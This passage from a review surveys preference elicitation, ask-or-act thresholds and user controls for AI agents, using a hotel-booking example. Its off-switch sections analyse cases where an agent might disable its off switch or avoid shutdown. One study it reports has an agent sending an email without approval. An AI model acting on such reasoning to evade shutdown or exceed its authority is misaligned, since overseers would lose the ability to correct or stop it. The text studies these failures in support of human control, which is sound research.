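*Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* compared the exact knowledge gradient with EUBO, random questions and a general-purpose rule called expected improvement. The tests used six mathematical functions with two to seven inputs, and each run had 100 comparisons after a random start. In one set of tests, simulated answers about the best 1% of options were wrong 10% of the time, and the knowledge gradient beat the other rules on five of the six functions. It also did well when the error rate rose to 30%.

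In a separate test where the answers contained no errors, EUBO came slightly closer to the best option than the knowledge gradient did (a gap of 0.0182, against 0.0191). The knowledge gradient still assumed noisy answers, so it avoided comparisons between similar options, even though these would have given reliable answers. An agent that overestimates how often its user makes mistakes could have the same problem.

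In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) extended EUBO to questions with more than two options, valuing each question by the expected utility of its best option. Their method beat the alternatives on five of six problems when each question had two options. With four options, it needed fewer questions to get equally close to the best option overall, and going from four to six helped less. But they counted questions rather than minutes, and Ou and colleagues found that people take longer to rank several results than to choose between two.

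The experiments also revealed a weakness in expected improvement, a method researchers often borrow from problems where software can measure each option directly. Once a good option's value is well known, the method leaves that option out of later questions, because measuring it again would be pointless. But the software can't learn whether a new hotel beats the favourite from a comparison that leaves out the favourite. Astudillo and colleagues proved that expected improvement can therefore fail to find the best option, however many questions the person answers.

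In all of these comparisons between rules, software answered the questions. Two of Astudillo and colleagues' test problems did start from real people's preferences, one about 100 kinds of sushi and the other about which of two animations looked more like fire. For the animations, the researchers fitted a model to 100 comparisons made by people and used the model to answer the questions.

### How long the questions take

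Lin and colleagues based their simulations on five pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta. Participants took an average of 7.8 to 12.7 seconds per comparison, depending on the pilot, and made errors in about 10% of them. The researchers estimated that 75 comparisons would take around 15 minutes.

At that speed, five hotel comparisons would take about a minute. The pilots measured how quickly people answer but not how many questions they will tolerate, and the participants were tuning systems as part of their job. Someone booking a hotel would presumably give up well before the 75th question.

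People may also have to wait while the software chooses the next question. Astudillo and colleagues' method took 7 to 12 seconds to find each question in problems with four to seven adjustable inputs. They suggest working out the next question for every possible answer while the person is still thinking. With a list of three hotels, there are only three pairs to ask about, so the delay would be negligible.

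### Learning more from a sentence than from a comparison

A comparison between two options gives the agent at most one bit of information, but a remark like "I'd rather walk than pay more, unless it's raining" takes a few seconds to type and bears on almost every pair of hotels. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses such remarks and keeps the Gaussian process. In each round, the software tries some new options, and a language model asks the user about the results. The language model reads everything the user has written so far and predicts which option the user would prefer in each of up to 64 pairs. A Gaussian process learns from these predicted comparisons and helps pick the options for the next round.

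Tests of LILO covered ten problems, including car design and office temperature, with eight rounds each. LILO improved faster than methods that received comparisons or even exact utility scores, especially in the early rounds, but its lead shrank as the other methods collected more data. A single message per round could help more than 8 to 16 comparisons. A language model that chose the options without the Gaussian process sometimes started well but then hardly improved.

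Two of their other results would be useful for a hotel agent. The language model's predictions were more reliable when it compared two options than when it scored each one. When it could label only a few pairs, choosing them with Astudillo and colleagues' rule worked better than choosing them at random.

A language model played the user, working from a written description of the true utility function, and in the main tests the same model also interpreted the messages. Real travellers have no such description, and many would struggle to find the right words, as Ellis and Huang's participants did. The figure of 8 to 16 comparisons is therefore probably too generous for human users. A single misread sentence could also make dozens of the predicted comparisons wrong in the same way, leaving the Gaussian process overconfident.

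### Asking now for the sake of later tasks

So far, we have considered only whether a question improves the current booking, but an agent that works for the same person for years can use the answer many times. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which knowing a person's seat preference improves each flight booking by 0.05, while asking about it carries a penalty of 0.15. An agent that considers one task at a time will never ask. Over four flights, the answer is worth 0.20, which is more than the penalty.

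Their agent values a missing preference by its expected benefit over all future tasks, minus the cost of asking:

value = E[sum of the gains over future tasks] − effort of answering − disclosure cost

Disclosing more sensitive information places a greater burden on the user. To estimate the gains from an answer, the agent works through sample tasks with and without it, then multiplies the average improvement by how often it expects such tasks to come up. For each preference, it can then ask now, reconsider the question later, or skip it, for example because the user has already refused to answer. A budget limits the questions in each interaction, and the agent starts with those that offer the most value relative to their burden on the user.

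Wang and colleagues tested this on 180 synthetic users with ten tasks each, such as booking flights, choosing restaurants and scheduling meetings. Each task had a maximum score of 1.

| Rule for asking | Questions per user | Total score | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Value for the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
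| Value for future tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Perfect knowledge of answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

Asking every question led to good bookings, but was worse overall than asking none once the burden of asking was included. Choosing questions with later tasks in mind did only slightly better than considering just the current task, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

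The advantage of looking ahead was clearer over 20 tasks. Of the missing preferences that were worth asking about and fitted the budget, 34% were worth it only because they would be used repeatedly. The rule that considered only the current task acquired 5% of these, and the one that looked ahead acquired 80%. Among users who had such preferences, looking ahead raised the score, after the deduction for asking questions, by 0.26, a statistically significant gain.

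More questions weren't always better, though. The agent with perfect knowledge acquired only 45% of these preferences and still scored higher. In the ten-task test, 39% of the preferences that the forward-looking agent asked about made no difference, compared with 3% for the agent with perfect knowledge. Predicting which tasks a user would need didn't help either, since the agent did just as well when it assumed that every kind of task was equally likely.

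An agent can plan for later tasks without asking about them early. The agent with perfect knowledge never acquired any of these repeat-use preferences before the first task that needed them. A travel agent can therefore wait until the first flight booking to ask about seats, as long as it counts the later flights when deciding whether to ask. The researchers set the penalties for asking in these tests, and a real user might find an apparently irrelevant question more annoying than they assumed.

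### Matching the question to what the agent doesn't know

Even on a well-chosen topic, an agent can ask the wrong question, because the right one depends on why it is unsure. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home assistant that is unsure whether to close the blinds. If it has mostly learned from other households, it should ask about a general habit, such as whether the user usually wants the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches the desk. If it knows the habit but not the present situation, it should ask whether the user is working on the screen right now. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, the assistant may do better to wait for another reading than to ask the user.

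A hotel agent can make the same distinctions:

| What the agent doesn't know | What it should do |
|---|---|
| How much this traveller usually minds walking | Ask for a comparison between a near hotel and a cheaper one |
| Whether this trip is different | Ask about luggage |
| Whether a listing gives the right distance | Check a map |

If the agent asked for a comparison based on a wrong distance, it could end up with a false belief about the traveller as well as the hotel.

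Sometimes an assistant has nothing left to learn by asking, because a person may like two hotels equally or choose differently from one trip to the next for no lasting reason. An and colleagues suggest that the assistant should then stop asking and pick the option that is easiest to reverse, or alternate between acceptable ones. They also suggest letting users limit the number of questions and postpone them. They offer no experimental evidence for these proposals.

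Information gain subtracts the noise that would remain in a traveller's answers even if the agent knew their utilities, but the result depends on what the model counts as noise. If a traveller picks the nearer hotel only when carrying a suitcase, a model without a luggage feature will treat the changes as random, and the agent will stop asking about a preference that one question could have explained. Before it stops asking, the agent should check whether the trips on which the traveller chose differently were unusual in some other way.

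## Deciding when to act, ask or hold back

Once an agent has found a hotel for a traveller, it can book it, ask the traveller to approve it, or do nothing. The best option depends on how likely the hotel is to suit the traveller, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much a question would inconvenience them.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses expected utility to derive a rule for when an agent should act, ask or hold back. Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and helped to schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to check the calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in what it could.

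### Two thresholds

Suppose that a right booking is worth 10 to the traveller, a wrong one costs 40, answering a question costs 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. The units don't matter, because doubling all the numbers would leave the decision unchanged. Suppose also that the traveller always answers correctly, and that the agent books nothing if the answer is no. If p is the probability that the hotel is right, the expected utilities are:

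- Act: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40
- Ask: 10p − 2
- Hold back: 0

The agent should hold back when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, and book without asking when p is above 0.95. Above 0.95, the value of acting, 50p − 40, is greater than the value of asking, 10p − 2.

| Probability that the hotel is right | Act | Ask | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −35 | **−1** | **0** |
| 0.50 | −15 | **3** | 0 |
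| 0.90 | 5 | **7** | 0 |
| 0.98 | **9** | 7.8 | 0 |

At 0.90, booking without asking would leave the traveller better off on average than doing nothing, but asking first would be even better. An agent that never considered asking would start booking at 0.8.

More generally, let B be the benefit of a right booking, L the loss from a wrong one, and c the cost of a question. The lower threshold is c/B and the upper one is 1 − c/L. B doesn't appear in the upper threshold because, if the booking is right, the traveller gets it whether or not the agent asks first. Asking only prevents mistakes, so the agent should skip the question once the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − p) × L, is smaller than c.

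If free cancellation reduces the loss caused by a wrong booking from 40 to 8, the upper threshold falls to 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. The lower threshold stays at 0.2.

In the earlier example, the traveller had picked Hotel A over Hotel B once, and the model gave a probability of 2/3 that they would do so again. If the right hotel is the one the traveller would pick when asked, p is 2/3. Asking is then worth 4.7, booking a non-refundable room is worth −6.7, and booking one with free cancellation is worth 4, so the agent should ask in both cases.

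Based on the same answer, the model assigned a 75% probability to A being the better of the two, since people sometimes pick the worse option by mistake. If "right" means better for the traveller, p is 0.75, and with free cancellation, booking and asking are both worth 5.5. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as a right booking before setting a threshold. The chance that A is the best of all three hotels, including C, is lower than the chance that it beats B, which is another reason to ask.

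### What moves the thresholds

The numbers in the rule depend on the situation as well as the traveller. The table shows four versions of the hotel booking.

| Situation | Hold back below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable room | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Free cancellation | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Non-refundable, and the traveller is in a meeting, so a question costs 5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Non-refundable, and the traveller approves 39% of wrong bookings | 0.69 | 0.92 |

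The agent should ask within a narrower range during a meeting, because an interruption does more harm then. If the harm from a question exceeded 8, the agent should never ask, and should instead act above 0.8 and hold back below it. But it can usually wait to ask until the meeting ends. Horvitz measured how long people looked at an email before opening the calendar, and found that they took longer over long messages, up to a limit. LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait before offering help.

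In the last row, the traveller no longer always answers correctly. The row assumes that they approve every right booking but also 39% of wrong ones, the share of flawed plans accepted in Zheng and colleagues' experiment by people who had answered no questions beforehand. At a probability of 2/3, asking for approval is now worth slightly less than nothing, because the traveller would let too many expensive mistakes through. The agent could instead show hotels A and B side by side, which is harder to approve without looking.

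LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier, but it implies a judgment about how bad mistakes are compared with questions. Someone who wants the agent to ask unless it is 95% sure is treating a mistake as 20 times as bad as a question. That may be sensible for a non-refundable room but far too cautious for one with free cancellation, so a single threshold for all bookings is a poor substitute for estimating how bad each mistake would be.

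The agent can also do part of the job. When LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user pick the day. A hotel agent could make a reservation that the traveller can cancel, or fill in the booking form and stop before payment.

The rule covers only a single booking. Because the user's answers also help with later bookings, the agent should ask more readily when it hardly knows the user, even if the predicted probability is the same. In an example from An and colleagues, a home assistant might adjust the lights itself if it has often seen what the user likes in that situation, but only suggest the change the first time the situation comes up.

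### Counting the user's corrections

The hotel example has one probability and one proposed booking, but a request like "book me somewhere near the conference" can have many meanings, and an agent first has to work out what they are. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, which uses a language model to identify the possible meanings and then compares the value of asking with the value of acting.

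REVOIR works in four steps:

1. A language model writes down several possible intents, such as "within a 15-minute walk" or "anywhere in the same district, as cheaply as possible". It scores how well each one fits the conversation so far, and the software turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. For each question it might ask, REVOIR simulates the answer that a user with each intent would give. It updates the weights, and then estimates how good its next action would be. The average result, minus the cost of reading and answering the question, is the value of asking.
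3. The value of acting is the expected quality of the best action now, plus the expected benefit of trying again if the user corrects it, minus the cost of the correction.
4. REVOIR asks if the value of asking is higher, and otherwise acts.

Unlike LookOut, REVOIR cannot hold back. A hotel agent would need that option for requests that it may have misread completely.

The third step treats a correction as information, which earlier methods for clarifying requests ignored. Suppose the traveller's answer to a question would always lead the agent to the right hotel. Asking is then worth 10 − 2 = 8, whatever the agent's current guess. Suppose also that the traveller would respond to a wrong booking by cancelling it, lowering utility by 8, and explaining the problem. The agent would then book the right hotel, for a final utility of 10 − 8 = 2. Acting is therefore worth 10p + 2(1 − p), which is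 more than 8 when p is above 0.75. An agent that treated its first booking as final would value a wrong one at −8 and ask whenever p was below 0.89.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks in which a user has hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the agent satisfies.

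| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| REVOIR with examples of other users, tested on those users | 58.8% |
| REVOIR with examples of other users, tested on new users | 56.0% |
| REVOIR without examples, tested on new users | 49.5% |
| Model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions | 44% |

With examples, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model, which had received extra training for this task. It also satisfied about 6 percentage points more preferences than an agent that always asked. Without examples, it roughly matched that agent while asking about one-eleventh as many questions. The examples helped, but a new hotel service might not have any. Even without them, REVOIR did better than the fine-tuned model.

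A second test used ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has several answers because there are several films. In one set of runs with a small language model, REVOIR asked an average of 5.2 questions when its first answer was final. When the simulated user could correct it, REVOIR asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections. Its score for correct answers rose slightly, from 0.55 to 0.57. A method that kept asking until it was certain enough asked more questions when corrections were allowed, 9.9 rather than 3.9, and also received two corrections.

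REVOIR's main benefit was saving the user time. An ordinary agent that used the same small model and could also receive corrections had the same score, 0.57, but needed 5.1 questions and corrections in total, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and found that it asked for very little clarification above the low setting. Its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the request.

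These were small models, well behind the best available by December 2026, so the pattern may not hold for newer agents. But developers shouldn't assume that longer thinking will lead a model to ask more useful questions. Another model in the tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, often avoided the problem by listing the actors from every version of the film. It scored well because the test did not penalise long answers. An agent booking a hotel can't use the same approach, because it would have to book a room for each possible meaning of the request.

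Language models played the users in both tests. The advantage remained when the simulated user gave an unhelpful reply to 20% of questions, such as "Just go with your best guess." Nine people read some of the conversations about ambiguous questions and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users may therefore correct an agent less often than the simulated users did in REVOIR's tests, and an agent that relies on corrections would then leave more mistakes in place.

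### Learning what the user will approve

REVOIR's beliefs concern what the user wants from one request. An agent could also learn, over many requests, which actions its user will let it take without asking. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes a policy gateway, software that checks each action before the agent carries it out and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Meta's Sentinel sorts Muse's actions into the same three groups, but Ou's gateway learns which actions belong in each group from the user's past approvals and denials.

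The gateway uses a Gaussian process much like the one for hotels. In place of the utility of each hotel, it estimates f(x), the user's tolerance for action x in its current context. The probability that the user approves is Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the same bell-curve function as before. Earlier, the model compared two hotels, while here it compares one action with the user's unstated limit. After some approvals and denials, the predicted probability for a new action is approximately

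Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where μ is the estimated tolerance and σ is its standard deviation. If μ is 2 and the gateway is certain of it, the probability is 98%. If μ is 2 but σ is also 2, it drops to 81%. With an upper threshold of 95%, the gateway would allow the first action and ask about the second, even though its best estimate is the same for both. For a kind of action it has never seen, it asks.

The kernel compares the tools, the contexts and how long ago each decision was made. Approving one action therefore makes the gateway more willing to allow similar ones, and recent decisions count for more than old ones. In a hotel agent, approving a €120 guesthouse in Vienna would count as evidence for allowing a similar one in Graz. Ou's own examples come from programming. If a user refuses a command that deletes a database table, the gateway becomes more cautious about a command that empties one.

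Ou tested the gateway in a simulation with 18 tools, eight levels of sensitivity and seven kinds of task. Each of the six runs had 1,500 decisions. The gateway learned from the first 560, used the next 490 to set its thresholds, and kept them fixed for the last 450. Halfway through, the simulated supervisor suddenly became less trusting.

| | Middle 490 decisions | Last 450 decisions |
|---|---|---|
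| Actions the gateway decided alone | 68% | 64% |
| Accuracy of those decisions | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Rate of wrongly allowed actions | 2.4% | 0.3% |

The last column is the better test, because the gateway had set its thresholds using the middle decisions. A simpler version that learned about each tool separately decided all of the middle actions on its own, but was right only 69% of the time. Most of the difference between the two came from the kernel's similarities between actions. The gateway had never asked about writing a file to a test folder, for example, but it decided that action correctly 98.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the simpler version.

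Over the last two phases, the gateway asked the supervisor 508 times, while a system that asked about everything would have asked 940 times. These figures don't quite fit the others, which suggest the gateway would have asked roughly 315 times if it asked about every action it did not decide alone. The saving is substantial either way, but its exact size is unclear.

In Ou's tests, the gateway judged 76.5% of decisions correctly when it asked about actions in its ask zone, the range between the two thresholds, and 78.4% when it asked the same number of questions about actions picked at random. The difference was small and varied between runs, but random questions also did better when the supervisor's tolerance stayed constant. Once the gateway is confident about a kind of action, it stops asking about it, so it may never find out that it was wrong or that the user has changed their mind.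 A hotel agent that books every room under €150 without asking could keep doing so after the traveller's employer cuts the limit to €120. Occasional questions about bookings that seem safe would help it catch such changes.

This study used a formula as the supervisor instead of a person. The formula approved actions according to the same probability rule as the gateway's model. The gateway had to infer changes in the supervisor's trust, but its kernel already allowed for tolerance to drift over time. The results show that the method can recover a pattern of approvals when people behave roughly as it assumes, but not how many mistakes it would make with a real user.

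Real users who tire of questions may approve everything without reading it, which the simulation leaves out. The gateway would count those approvals as tolerance for risk and stop asking just when the user was paying the least attention. It also predicts whether the user will approve an action, not whether the action is good for them. Finally, it applies the same two thresholds to every action, whereas under the expected-utility rule, a 96% chance of approval is enough to book a refundable room but may be far too low for an irreversible payment.

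### Why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer

The uncertainty that makes it worthwhile for an agent to ask a question also gives the agent its own reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument about robots that might resist being turned off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal if it is turned off.

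In the off-switch game, a robot is designed to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Let U be the action's value to the human, and let switching off have a value of 0. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). If the robot decides alone, the most it can expect is the larger of 0 and the average of U. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better when the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

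In the hotel example, if asking is free and the booking has a 0.9 probability of being right, booking at once is worth 5 and asking is worth 9. The difference of 4 is the 10% chance of a wrong booking multiplied by the loss of 40 that the traveller would prevent. The difference falls to 0.4 at a probability of 0.99, and to zero if the agent is certain.

The argument that a robot should let a human switch it off depends on the human's decision being informative. If the human presses the switch, the robot has evidence that it misjudged what the human wanted. Being switched off by lightning would give it no evidence about whether its plan was good, so it has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

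Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, repeated the argument with a Gaussian process that learns from comparisons. In 1,000 simulations, the robot received 30 noisy preferences and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer to the human. Versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, while a version that stored only its best estimate of the utilities never did. The choice of approximation for the posterior made little difference, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was much better than none.

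Benavoli and colleagues also added a penalty for messages. With any penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes. The hotel rule gives the same result, because an agent that sees no chance of a mistake expects no benefit from asking to offset the penalty of 2. Lowering the penalty keeps the user in control for longer. If it falls from 2 to 1, the threshold for booking a non-refundable room without asking rises from 0.95 to 0.975.

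In both papers, acting without the human's approval counts as disabling the off switch. But a hotel agent could book a room without asking and still stop immediately when told to. The game explains why such an agent might have an incentive to accept correction, but it doesn't guarantee that the traveller can stop it.

### When the reason to defer fails

#### The human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They derived a formula for the advantage of waiting over the best alternative when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

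advantage = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions closely follow the action's value. The second is the value lost when the human overrules the robot's best guess without good reason.

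Suppose μ is 1 and the human's decisions are as noisy as the traveller's answers in the earlier examples. With a σ of 0.5, the advantage of waiting is −0.13, so the robot should act without asking. With a σ of 1 the advantage is −0.02, but with a σ of 2 it is +0.32, so the robot should wait. An agent can therefore be right to ignore a fallible person, but only if its confidence is justified.

A designer also cannot solve the problem by making the agent less confident than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty gave the robot more reason to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

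#### The model is wrong

An agent defers because it expects the human's response to improve its estimate. If its model contains an error, it may be confident without good reason, and the response may not change its estimate. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a game where there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error in the robot's reward function.

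One action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. An alternative action is always worth 1. The faulty robot calculates the value of the first action as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the human tells it about θ. If θ is 1, the actual result is −50. This happens in 5% of games, and the loss averages 2.5 per game over all games, which is more than the human can gain in the rest.

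Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot treats the command only as evidence about θ, because the robot would still choose the harmful action under either value of θ. When Carey hard-coded the robot to obey the command, it avoided the loss and the human's expected gain was 0.9. But the problem returned when the robot could avoid the situation in which the human could give the command.

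A hotel agent that mistakenly treats higher prices as better could ask its user about walking, noise and breakfast and still book the most expensive room. Missing information can lead to similar mistakes. An agent whose model leaves out luggage may be very confident that the traveller will enjoy a 25-minute walk. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys less often than it should when its model lacks some of the features that matter to a person, and more often when its model includes extra, irrelevant features. The paper suggests checking for missing features by looking at how the robot responds to a person's first order. A robot with the right features should nearly always obey that order, so if its model recommends disobeying, the model is probably missing something.

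#### The uncertainty runs out

As an agent learns what a user wants, it has less reason to defer to them. This is harmless if the agent ends up with the right beliefs. An agent that books hotels and has correctly learned its user's tastes over 50 trips should ask less often than it did on the first. But if the agent's model can't represent what the user wants, more data may make it certain of the wrong answer. It will then have no more reason to accept correction than an agent with a fixed goal.

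An agent that plans ahead and expects to learn what the human wants by watching may prefer to stay switched on, learn more and then act on its own judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game does not cover this case, because the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They note that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

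People want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers got the model wrong. Defenders of the approach can correctly reply that the wrong model is still the real fault, since an agent that learned the right preferences would not need to defer, but that does not help in those cases.

#### The agent knows something the human doesn't

Even if the human is rational and the agent's model is correct, the agent may not defer to the human when they have different information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that a robot acting in the human's interests sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because the human might stop a good action for lack of information. For example, a hotel agent may have read that Hotel A is closing for repairs, while the traveller sees only that Hotel B costs €30 more. The agent could have a reason to book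 B without asking, since the traveller might reject it over the price.

The obvious remedy is for the agent to explain, and Garber and colleagues found that better communication never lowers the expected benefit to the person and the agent. But they also found that limited communication can make the agent defer less often than it would with none. Sending a sentence about the repairs takes so little effort that a hotel agent should usually do so and wait for the answer.

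*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats an instruction to shut down as part of the human's message to the robot, alongside their preferences about the task. As its title indicates, the paper argues that uncertainty alone is not enough for safety. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank another completely, so that no number of good bookings could outweigh an order to stop. The hotel agent's thresholds can't represent this priority because they assign a finite penalty to every mistake. The agent therefore needs a fixed rule to obey an order to stop, whatever its estimates.

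## Setting limits and keeping the power to stop the agent

An order to stop helps only if it arrives in time, and an agent can book a hotel in seconds. Much of a user's control therefore has to come from limits they set before the agent starts. Scope is the set of actions, amounts and accounts that the user has authorised. For the trip to Vienna, the traveller might let the agent search travel sites, read their calendar and book one refundable room for up to €450 in total, and nothing else. An agent may learn from past approvals when to ask, but only the traveller can change these limits.

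### Six kinds of control

| Control | What it prevents | Attention it takes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Actions unrelated to the task, such as reading bank statements | Some thought at the start | The user grants too much to avoid later interruptions |
| Spending cap | Large losses | Choosing a number | A bad purchase costs less than the cap |
| Approval before certain actions | Mistakes the user can spot in advance | An interruption each time | The user approves out of habit |
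| Delay or undo period | Mistakes the user notices soon afterwards | A glance, unless something is wrong | Time runs out before the user looks |
| Live view | Long tasks that go off course | Constant, if the user relies on it | Nobody is watching |
| Revocation | Any further actions | Almost none until the user needs it | Old permissions still work somewhere else |

The wording of a spending cap determines which payments it blocks. A cap of €150 a night rules out Hotel C, but it doesn't stop an agent from booking Hotel B twice because the confirmation page failed to load. A cap of €450 for the whole trip stops the second payment, because two bookings would come to €840. Neither cap helps the agent choose between A and B.

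Approval protects users only if they read what they are approving. Zheng and colleagues' participants often accepted flawed plans, even with no money or other work to distract them. *Helping Users Adopt and Delegate Agency to Autonomous Agents in Everyday Life* (Verame, 2018) describes an older experiment in which pilots and flight dispatchers planned routes using software. They relied too much on its suggestions, especially when they saw one before trying to plan a route themselves, and sometimes accepted a route without evaluating it.

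Frequent requests probably make this worse. If an agent asks 20 times a week for permission to open a web page and once for permission to spend €420, the user may approve all 21 requests without reading them. The agent should ask only about actions that matter, and show the details that could be wrong, such as the dates and the cancellation deadline. A careless approval can also be used against the user later. Google Cloud gives the example of someone who wants teal shoes but approves a purchase of blue ones. The signed approval gives the merchant evidence that the buyer saw the blue shoes and agreed to them.

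A delay takes less attention than an approval because the user has to respond only if something is wrong. For example, an agent could hold an email for ten minutes before sending it. Waiting works less well for a hotel because the last room may go to someone else, so the agent can usually do better by booking a refundable room at once and treating the cancellation period as the delay. A delay is a poor safeguard for a large payment made while the user is asleep, because the agent treats silence as consent.

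A live view, such as the one for Dots, saves a traveller little effort if they have to watch every step of a hotel booking. It is more useful for checking on a long task now and then, and for working out afterwards what went wrong.

Revoking an agent's access stops future actions, but it doesn't cancel a room the agent has already booked. Revocation can also be incomplete, because the agent may have permissions in several places. A travel site may have given it an access token, a digital pass that lets software use an account without the password. If the traveller removes the agent's access to their email but forgets the travel site, the token may still work.

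### What students wanted to approve

Users also need to decide which actions should require their approval. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech complete five tasks with OpenClaw. This open-source agent runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. The tasks used made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5, including how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

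| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible? | Success | Trust | Wanted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
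| Find the final version of an assignment and check it | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted approval for the email significantly more than for any other task. They also trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. All 20 commented that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview.

Privacy and stakes alone can't explain the difference, because the assignment check had the same privacy rating as the email and higher stakes, yet students wanted approval for it least. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want more control when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. But they also classed the assignment check as irreversible, even though the agent only identified the right file and the student would still have had to submit it. A simpler reading is that students were happy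 to receive advice, even about something important, but wanted a say before the agent did anything that affected someone else. The tasks differed in too many ways to settle the question, as the researchers acknowledge.

They use the term "delegation regret" for a user's regret that an agent acted without permission, even though it did the job well. The students' comments were mainly about permission, though poor output could account for part of the reaction to the email, which had the lowest success rating. One student thought it risky to send the email unchecked, "but it did a good job with the information provided". Eight students were also surprised that OpenClaw had saved a schedule file on the computer, but had no complaint about the schedule itself.

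So the regret seems to have come mostly from the agent overstepping its authority, even though the task was to draft *and send* the email. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text, an expectation nobody had stated. A developer therefore can't assume that "book me a hotel" includes permission to pay for one without a final check.

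None of the rating scales measured regret, so the researchers inferred it from the comments and the other ratings. Every student did the tasks in the same order. The version of OpenClaw in the study sent emails without showing them to the students first, so the study partly measured a reaction to that design. But the students objected even though they knew that no professor would receive the email.

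In Dizon and colleagues' experiment, students used an assistant as much for deleting records as for looking them up. When Pochampally and colleagues asked which safeguards the students wanted, 15 of the 20 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. These findings are compatible, because people can hand over a risky task as readily as a safe one and still want to approve its last step.

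The researchers propose separate rules for each type of action. A user might have the agent always ask before sending an email, never ask before searching files, and ask once before saving a file and then remember the answer. They warn that people who face too many settings may choose rules that are far too strict or far too loose.

### Switching between modes at home

One way to keep the settings simple is to offer a few overall modes. Researchers at the University of Southampton and their colleagues tried this in people's homes about a decade before Dots and Muse. Their software, described in *Tariff Agent* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2015), could switch a household's electricity tariff every day. It had one mode for suggesting a tariff, one for switching semi-automatically and one for switching by itself. Users could change the mode whenever they liked.

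The first trial had ten participants and lasted 14 days. The researchers gave each participant a budget of £30 and deducted the daily cost of the household's real electricity use under the chosen tariff. At the end, participants received what was left as a shopping voucher. Their actual electricity bills didn't change.

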